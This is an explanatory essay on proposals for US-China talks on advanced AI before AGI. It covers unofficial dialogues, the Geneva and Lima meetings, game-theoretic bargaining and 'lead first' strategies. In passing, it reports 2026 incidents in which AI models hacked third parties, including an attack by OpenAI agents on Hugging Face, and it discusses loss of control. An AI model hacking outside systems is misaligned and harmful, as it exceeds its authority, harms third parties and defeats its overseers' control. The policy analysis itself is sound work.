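# US-China talks before AGI as a safeguard against crisis escalation

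## What the proposal is, and what talks there had been by 2025

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have occasionally discussed its dangers. Some analysts and former officials want the two governments to start regular talks on advanced AI soon, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If something alarming happened, officials on each side would already know whom to call, what the other side means by the terms it uses, and what steps both have agreed to take.

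The proposal does not depend on slowing AI down. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis (2025) championed rapid progress, wanted American companies to keep pushing forward, and opposed a pre-emptive pause. He still thought that the AI powers should immediately find out what each believes AGI would do and how each might act if it came. He cited the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders misread each other even though both privately had a horror of nuclear war. Jake Sullivan (2026), who worked to keep the American lead in AI as President Joe Biden's national security adviser, takes a similar position in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, arguing that the intensity of the competition is itself a reason to talk.

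### The terms

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ, as do views on how near it is. In a Brookings panel discussion, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, contrasted AGI with AI that helps to guide a missile. The missile AI does one task, whereas a government might turn to AGI for large strategic decisions, including whether to go to war. Schneider treats AGI as a matter of degree, and thinks what matters in practice is how capable leaders believe a system to be, because that belief determines how much they hand over to it.

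A dialogue is a series of regular meetings at which two sides exchange views and agree on terms and procedures. Chinese and British officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025. An incident channel is an agreed line, with named users and procedures, that one government uses in an emergency to warn or question another about a serious AI event. The US and China had no such channel in 2025. The nearest military equivalent is the Defense Telephone Link, a direct line between their defence ministries agreed in 2008.

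A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or a code of conduct, that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. One example is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the Geneva meeting described below, while Track II talks are unofficial ones between experts, often with officials' knowledge. In August 2024, for instance, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, joined a video meeting on AI co-chaired on the American side by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). R. David Edelman,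 an American participant in another such dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that these talks appeal because experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

### Why "before"

The case for holding talks before AGI rests on comparing how long the talks would take with how long the two countries may have, and it requires no particular forecast. There is some evidence about how long talks take. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out at the Brookings event that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council took ten years to agree on a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Sullivan says that a single sentence on AI and nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate with China. There is no agreement on how much time remains before AGI, so these figures will alarm a reader who expects it in three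 years but not one who expects it in thirty.

In a second version of the timing claim, talks become harder after AGI arrives, however long anyone has prepared. The Oman Observer column *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI*, which draws on Mundie's ideas, makes this case and proposes much more than a phone line between the two powers. It argues that unless they first build common standards of trust into AGI systems, they will be unable to do anything together afterwards, since neither will trust what the other's systems touch.

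Early talks might produce understanding, working procedures, or limits on AI itself. Understanding means that each government learns what the other fears and what it means by its terms. Procedures settle who contacts whom after an incident, by what route and with what information. Limits restrict what AI either country builds or how it uses AI. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, two governments can understand each other well and have no procedure for a crisis, or run a good hotline while building whatever they like. Compliance with limits also has to be verified, a problem the other two mostly avoid, and Sullivan notes that it is far easier to count missiles than algorithms. Talks up to 2025 produced some understanding, mainly among people outside government, and one narrow statement of principle about the use of AI, but no working procedure for an AI incident.

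### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of these talks is an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started it in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped to start it, recalled at the Brookings event that there was then much talk of an AI arms race in both capitals but little contact between them on the subject. He and his colleagues feared that each country would build up its military AI in response to the other's, with no way to explain what it was doing, until the two drifted into a conflict that neither wanted. They chose a two-country format because they believed that useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

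The group published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off the discussions. Each side wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. He reasoned that a country has a motive to cut corners if it believes its rival is unaware of those failures and careless about safeguards. Seeing the rival's own list of failures weakens that motive.

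The Chinese and American experts took longer to agree on vocabulary. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that by February 2023 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that the two teams had reached a joint interpretation of 25. A year later, at their ninth round, they were discussing the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The glossary came out in August 2024, almost five years after the first meeting. Dong Ting, who worked on it for the Chinese side, valued the disagreements as much as the definitions, because arguing over "meaningful human control" showed the two teams where their ideas of risk differed.

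The group also worked through imagined crises. Schneider wrote accident scenarios that did not reveal whether China or the United States was at fault. The scenarios covered the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons, disinformation, and AI in nuclear decisions. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found it informative how their choices differed, since each side tended to write about what it feared most.

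The dialogue had held eleven rounds by January 2025, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* gives a later total of twelve. Its standing with governments is hard to judge. Officials might well listen to the participants, since Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, led the American team at that time and the Chinese team included two retired senior colonels. But Schneider said that nobody on the panel could speak for either military, and Xiao Qian, who thought the experts had come to trust one another, conceded that political tension had limited their progress. Most of the work concerned military uses of AI that already existed or soon would. The two teams were further apart on AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, doubted that the current technical path leads there, although Xiao Qian described a fierce debate on the point within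 China.

### Woodside and Geneva

Official talks began with a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirms the agreement from the Chinese side. The governments had agreed to meet, but the form and content of the meetings remained open, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed when it called the result modest. A Los Angeles Times article from the week of President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026 recounts that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about creating an emergency line for AI, a kind of red phone,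 though the American readout does not mention one.

The first round of talks, and the only one under Biden, took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the delegations compared their approaches to AI safety and risk, and the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its website, also begins with risks and governance. It adds that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and stated its "solemn position" on American restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, and that nobody had expected otherwise.

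Four people who were in the room told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. They said the Americans wanted to discuss loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts in ways its makers can no longer stop. The Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

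Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the round failed because the United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the round "shambolic" in *From Geneva* and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let each side arrive with its own agenda.

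Chinese accounts support only part of this. A fuller foreign ministry readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, confirms that a diplomat responsible for North America led the delegation and that the delegation objected to American restrictions. But the readout also lists representatives of the science and technology ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, so Singer's description of the Chinese team may be too simple, though the list gives little indication of the representatives' expertise. Neither government's public account mentions loss of control, so the claim that the Chinese side dismissed it rests on the participants' recollections. Those recollections are consistent with the doubts about AGI that Chinese scholars expressed at Brookings some months later.

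Sullivan judges the talks less harshly than Hass does. He grants that Geneva produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Geopolitechs judged at the time that a calm conversation was a success in itself, and expected another round. In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time", in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), but it never took place.

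### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi reached the one substantive agreement of the period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and called for prudence in developing military AI. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

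The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and communications, all of which shape what a leader believes when making that decision. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstates the agreement when it describes it as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The sentence also does not define human control or give either country a way to check that the other maintains it.

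On the day of the statement, Sullivan said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and presented the statement as a basic principle to build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He later argued that even this was hard to obtain, because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China would have to break with Russia publicly. Kahl noted with pride that the Brookings-Tsinghua experts had earlier agreed on the same principle unofficially, though this doesn't show that they influenced either government.

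### The lapse of 2025

When Sullivan was asked in Lima whether Trump's incoming team would carry the agreement forward, he said he had no assurances. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that he had urged Trump's advisers during the handover to pick up the dialogue, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. This is one side's version of a handover between political opponents, but it is consistent with the new administration's public positions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the administration avoided the word "safety", and cites Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing" would not win the AI future.

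The US and China held no official AI talks in 2025. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described talks planned for September 2026 as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. The change of president explains only part of the gap, since the second round had already failed to take place in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure. China held official AI talks with Britain in May 2025, attended by several of the ministries represented at Geneva, so it had not given up such talks in general (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

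Experts continued to meet unofficially. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written in 2026 by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Participants could compare definitions and work through accident scenarios, but they could not commit a ministry to answer a call. The two governments returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an official dialogue on AI.

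## The case for talking before AGI arrives

By the time Trump and Xi agreed to official talks in May 2026, analysts had been urging such talks for more than two years. They disagreed about what the talks should achieve, but most of them relied on some form of the same argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Sooner or later, an event involving advanced AI will badly frighten one of the two governments.
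2. The leaders who must respond will have little time and poor information.
3. If their officials have no contacts on the other side and no shared terms, they will assume the worst about what the other side is doing.
4. Contacts and shared terms take years to build.
5. The two governments must therefore build them before the event.

All four premises make claims about facts, so evidence can count for or against them, though the first two are partly forecasts.

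### How far the premises can be tested

An announcement alone might cause alarm. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research institute, described such a case to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the US government would do if a leading company said its next model could supply the equivalent of a million of the world's best programmers at the touch of a button. He thought such a capability could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. If the company were Chinese, Washington would have to decide quickly whether the claim was true and what Beijing meant to do with the model.

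A crisis might also start with an accident. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked third parties. Such events were hypothetical when the argument first appeared, so its first premise is now easier to believe. But the think tank also suspects that the shock made leaders on both sides more willing to talk. If so, these incidents had the opposite effect to the one the argument predicts. An American model that damaged Chinese banks or power stations would be a harder test of that willingness.

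How much time leaders would have depends on the event. A cyberattack by AI agents might unfold in hours, whereas one country might pull ahead in AI over many months. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, considers the slower case. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur, because AGI may emerge gradually and unobserved. This supports the claim that leaders would have poor information but weakens the claim that they would have little time, since they might face a long period of unease with no single moment of alarm.

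"Before AGI" is a poor deadline because nobody may be able to tell when it has passed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. In either case, contacts that are ready only when AGI arrives would be late. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) use a more practical deadline in *Before the first AI crisis*, saying that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before that crisis.

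The claim that officials will assume the worst is about human behaviour, so historians can look for past cases. Pethokoukis found one in his colleague Kyle Balzer's study of the Cold War strategist James Schlesinger. American analysts once wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range bombers and missiles, and the United States built rapidly to catch up. The analysts had reasoned that Soviet planners wanted what American planners would have wanted in their place. But the Soviets remembered the German invasion of 1941, expected the next attack to come from Western Europe too, and put their effort into shorter-range weapons.

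This is a clear case of assuming the worst, but it is weaker evidence that talks would prevent it. Schlesinger blamed the analysts for projecting their own outlook onto the Soviets, and people can keep doing that however many meetings they hold. A government also has little reason to correct a rival that overestimates how many missiles it has.

The best-documented premise is that building contacts and agreeing on terms takes years. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary took almost five years, and the single sentence agreed in Lima took more than one year. Sullivan adds that the superpowers needed years to devise export controls, testing rules and verification for nuclear weapons, and decades of diplomacy to maintain them. The Moscow-Washington hotline is a notable exception, as the two governments agreed on it the year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador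 in Washington had to send his messages by a telegraph runner, and could only pray that the man would not stop on the way. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, used the history of that hotline to argue for a similar line on AI.

So hostile governments can set up a direct line quickly after a serious enough scare. But Ruhl argued in Lawfare that the United States and China should not wait for an AI version of the Cuban crisis. That crisis ended well enough for the American and Soviet governments to learn from it, and nobody can count on the same luck again. Still, the case shows that some preparations take longer than others. Governments can name officials and connect a telephone in months, but agreeing on what words mean may take years.

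This is a problem for advocates who expect AGI soon. If a shared vocabulary takes five years to develop and AGI arrives in three, the vocabulary will be late even if work starts today. Short forecasts therefore favour the simplest arrangements, while people with longer forecasts have the best reason to work on definitions.

### What earlier talks are supposed to supply

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates two aims that discussions of AI diplomacy often mix. Governance regimes require or forbid certain behaviour to make military crises involving AI less likely, while preparedness regimes are meant to limit the consequences of crises that happen anyway. The argument for early talks is mainly about preparedness. It starts from the assumption that something will go wrong, and concerns what officials would then wish they had arranged.

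In a crisis, US and Chinese officials would want to know whom they were dealing with. An official who has met a counterpart several times has some idea of how much authority that person has, how quickly they can get an answer from their superiors, and how they sound when reading from a script. One meeting, like the one in Geneva, is not enough to learn this. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that earlier US-China dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow, and both sides saw some practical or strategic value in attending.

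AI adds a complication that the nuclear hotline did not have, because competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, as Sullivan points out. A company's engineers would probably be the first to understand an incident, and an American official taking a call from Beijing might know less than they did. The official would need contacts inside the companies as well as in the Chinese government. Singer wants the US government to work closely with the leading developers on any dialogue with China, partly because they know their systems best and partly to avoid giving away secrets.

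Officials would also need to agree on what key terms mean. If an American official reported a "loss of control", a Chinese counterpart could think that a chatbot had ignored its instructions or that a system was copying itself across the internet, and these call for very different responses. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the phrase has many definitions in China. The Center for American Progress, which cites Qian, proposes that the governments start by defining a "genuine security threat", narrowly at first. It took that term from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted any talks to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition.

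Agreed words help officials describe an alarming event, but officials also have to recognise one. To do that, they need to know how the other country's laboratories normally test models, what they do when a test goes badly, and how often they suspend work. Otherwise, routine events can look sinister. If a Chinese laboratory suddenly cut its systems off from the internet, an American analyst unfamiliar with its standard safety procedures could not tell whether it was following one of them or hiding a breakthrough.

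This picture is still sketchy. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to a count by the group Concordia that Jewish World Review carried in September 2026. Singer would fill in some of the gaps through talks on testing. The two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault. He says neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or the specialist biological knowledge it has put into them. He has some reason to think the comparison would be useful, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's.

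Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would go further and tell China what has gone wrong in America. The Center for American Progress quotes her view that honesty about what Americans are observing, and what they are doing about it, is "a huge way to influence China". It suggests opening the official dialogue with a technical briefing on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, at which Chinese delegates could ask questions. The briefing would make loss of control a less theoretical worry for the Chinese side and give them a real American accident to compare with later ones.

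Lastly, officials could rehearse their response to an incident. A written procedure may name the people to call and still fail because nobody has decided who translates technical terms, or whether a company must release its records to a foreign government. An exercise reveals such gaps when nothing is at stake. The accident scenarios in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue were a start, but the participants were not the people who would handle a real incident.

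### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Another reason for early talks, separate from managing crises, is that rivals may find it easier to agree while neither knows which of them will come out ahead. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for early collaboration on these grounds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A party that could either win or lose has a selfish reason to want fair treatment for both winner and loser.

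Bostrom also saw that early talks are hard to start because few people think the matter important enough at that stage. He therefore suggested starting with a pledge, which he called the common good principle: superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A government can sign such a pledge early because it gives up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

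Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the idea with an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each government puts its own chance of winning at 50 per cent. Each values x units at log x, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

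With base-10 logarithms, the value of the race to either side is then

½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is also the value of 100 units held for certain, since log 100 = 2. If the two governments instead agreed in advance to split the 10,000 units evenly, each would have 5,000, or fifty times as much.

The bargain becomes harder to strike as one side pulls ahead. On the same assumptions, the race is worth 10^(4p) units to a government whose chance of winning is p. A government with a 90 per cent chance would value the race at about 4,000 units and still accept an even split, but at 95 per cent the value rises to about 6,300 units and it would refuse. Forethought estimates that both governments would accept an even split only if each one's chance of winning is between roughly 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, some unequal deal is still better for both than a race,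 but the gain from any deal shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If governments valued resources in proportion to the amount, the race would be worth 5,000.5 units to each side and the even split 5,000, so there would be no reason to make a deal. *Superintelligence 28* raises a similar worry that, although people normally get less out of each extra unit of wealth, this may be less true in future if wealth can buy things like more time. The two governments must also agree on the odds of winning. If each is 95 per cent sure that it will win, each will demand at least 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. Such overconfidence is quite possible, since both governments have declared that they mean to lead the world in AI.

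Even a deal that is easy to sign may be hard to keep. Forethought accepts that once one side is confident it could take most of the resources by breaking the agreement, it has a strong reason to do so. This is a commitment problem, because a state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The two countries could grow in step and punish each other's small breaches, but this works only if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Other remedies rely on AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the government that built them. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some remedy would work, but nobody has tried the AI-based methods, and leaders might find them too strange to accept.

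Crisis procedures would demand much less of the two countries than an agreement to divide the world's future wealth. Before either country has a clear lead, each can imagine both giving and receiving a warning about a runaway system, so a rule that requires warnings looks fair to both. The leading country would have some reason to break the rule, since every warning it gave would reveal a little about its most advanced systems. But that temptation would be far weaker than the temptation to break a wealth-sharing agreement and take everything.

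### Who has made the case, and how the versions differ

The best-known case for early talks is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison of Harvard. They argued that there was a "narrow window of opportunity" for guidelines on the most dangerous uses of AI. Only the United States and China could then train the most sophisticated models, so two governments could settle matters that would later involve many. Restraints also had to come before each society built AI into its security, that is, before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts thought likely within five years.

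Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately about how each saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Biden and Xi met at Woodside the next month, but nothing so elaborate followed. Kissinger and Allison also said that AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, yet creating an international agency would require them. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, in ASPI's Strategist, objected that Washington would struggle to enlist Beijing in controlling the spread of AI while its own export controls were aimed at China. The Geneva talks later ran into this problem.

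Many later proposals were more modest. In 2024, Ruhl wanted a hotline. In May 2025, Pethokoukis wanted governments to find out what each believed about AGI. He made the argument in his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, and drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. He quoted an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Talks could hardly settle whether China would pause, but they might give US leaders somewhat more information about it.

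RAND's paper of August 2025 grounded the argument more firmly in the two countries' incentives. As RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) summarises it, the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieved AGI, but AGI could also give both reasons to reduce that risk. Some cooperation would probably help both avoid outcomes that neither wanted. That cooperation would not happen by itself, and the researchers saw "an urgency now" to start deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomacy.

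According to the paper, that effort is meant to lay a foundation for cooperation where possible and to keep competition from turning into an avoidable war. The second purpose can be achieved even if the first is not, because two governments that never agree on any restriction could still benefit from knowing how the other would react to a breakthrough. This makes RAND's case more robust than Kissinger and Allison's. Mazarr, another RAND expert, asks for more than dialogue in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

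Trump's visit to Beijing prompted a new round of proposals for limited talks in May 2026. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, called for a narrow conversation about extreme risks. He ruled out trading chips for safety promises and thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. He believed the talks could go better than in 2024 because China had begun to invest more in AI safety and no longer left extreme risks to the Americans. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) argued that the governments should aim for a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomed crisis channels but warned against any drift towards enforceable limits, arguing that such limits would let other countries catch up.

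These authors would disagree about a treaty, but all of them could support the same first meeting. That helps explain why the idea has broad support. It also means the support may not last once a meeting has to produce results.

Some recent versions of the argument rely on self-interest instead of trust. Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, has argued for "AI safety in parallel", which Carnegie describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. The phrase suggests that each country would mainly do its own safety work. The Center for American Progress makes the self-interested case in more detail. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank supposes that Beijing feels able to manage its own laboratories and is more worried that an American company under pressure from investors will rush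 out a model it cannot control. Beijing would then want to see how the United States deals with that risk, whatever it thinks of American intentions.

The view that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI is an inference, drawn mainly from a speech in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Public speeches are a poor guide to private fears. Still, the case for cooperation does not depend on either side's generosity. The Center for American Progress argues that American laboratories should publish some of their research on keeping AI under control even if China publishes nothing in return, because safer Chinese models would also make Americans safer. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) takes a similar position from the Chinese side, arguing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

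The think tank's aims are almost as ambitious as Kissinger and Allison's. It wants the governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed of AI development. Kissinger and Allison had dismissed a pause, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump had chosen to lead the American side, similarly said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not.

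### From meeting to believing

The weakest step in the argument comes after its conclusion. Even if the two governments build contacts and agree on terms in time, doing so will prevent escalation only if leaders act on what they hear, and none of the premises shows that they would.

If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American port, an official in Beijing might call Washington to say that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the call is useful as evidence only to the extent that it would be hard to fake. Suppose the president thought accident and attack equally likely before the call. If he believed that a guilty government would always make such a call, it should not change his estimate. If he believed that a guilty government could give such a convincing account only one time in five, he should now think an accident five times as likely as an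 attack.

Meetings held before a crisis can make it harder to fake an AI failure. American experts who know how a Chinese laboratory records its AI agents' actions can ask for the records and notice if something is missing. Experts who have read the other side's account of how its systems fail can judge whether a reported failure fits that account. Friendly relations alone help much less, because an honest counterpart may unknowingly repeat something false that his superiors told him.

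The people who have met must also be able to get the message to the person who decides whether to retaliate. Experts in both countries share similar concerns about where AI is heading, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, but they don't make that decision. Officials are closer to the people who do, but they change jobs. The official dialogue lapsed in 2025 after a change of US president, so contacts that take years to build may disappear in weeks.

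Each government is also preparing for the other to be an enemy. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, but it wants US officials to rehearse possible action to keep China from building AGI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each recommendation may be prudent, but a Chinese official who has read all three has reason to doubt a reassuring call from Washington. Even the Center for American Progress, whose first proposal is an "AI red phone," concedes that the two countries have a mixed history with such lines.

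Advocates can reply that a call can help even if the president doubts the caller. He may still hold off for a few hours while his experts examine the records, but only if the caller offers something they can check quickly and the president thinks waiting is safe. He is least likely to think so if he fears that the other country is about to gain an irreversible lead.

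## The case for securing a lead first

A large US lead in AI is one way to keep a president from fearing that China is about to gain an irreversible lead. Some American strategists base their whole policy on this idea. They want Washington to widen its lead before bargaining with Beijing, so that it can bargain from strength. A few see no point in bargaining at all.

### A deal offered from strength

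Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up military research so much that a country could make decades of progress in a few years. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition used weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's to defeat the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

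In his view, the United States could easily lose such a lead. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might be able to build bigger data centres. It could make up for weaker research by stealing American algorithms.

The size of the lead matters for safety as well as for power. Aschenbrenner expects that engineers may have to slow down at critical moments, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead can do this without losing its lead, but one only two months ahead will rush on for fear that its rival will overtake it. He also expects a safety treaty to be unstable in a close race, because a country that secretly broke it might win outright.

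He would offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system. The United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits, and backed the arrangement with its military power.

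The precedent fits smaller countries better than it fits a main rival. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and tested its own bomb three years later.

Aschenbrenner's timing is also the opposite of Bostrom's. In Forethought's example, a side that is certain to win gains almost nothing from a deal. Aschenbrenner replies that a deal would spare the winner a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But the commitment problem would remain, and China might act before it became too weak to enforce the bargain. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least initially.

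Others doubt that a lead would be worth so much. In the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival has many ways to protect its weapons, including decoys. Mark Brakel, in a reply to Aschenbrenner that the Future of Life Institute republished, objects that AGI may not be controllable, in which case winning the race might gain the winner nothing. Aschenbrenner would probably answer that the risk of losing control is why he wants a long lead.

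### How Amodei's position changed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, the "entente", in 2024. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the central passage, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. More and more of the world would join, isolating the coalition's worst adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

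The plan treated China more as a country to isolate than as one to negotiate with, and Amodei held this view for some time. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found that he still framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, which says that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid wasting it.

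In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

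His view of China changed much less. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone and wants stronger action against chip smuggling and model theft. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. A later one might set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thinks any agreement must either be one that each side can verify well or be so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage.

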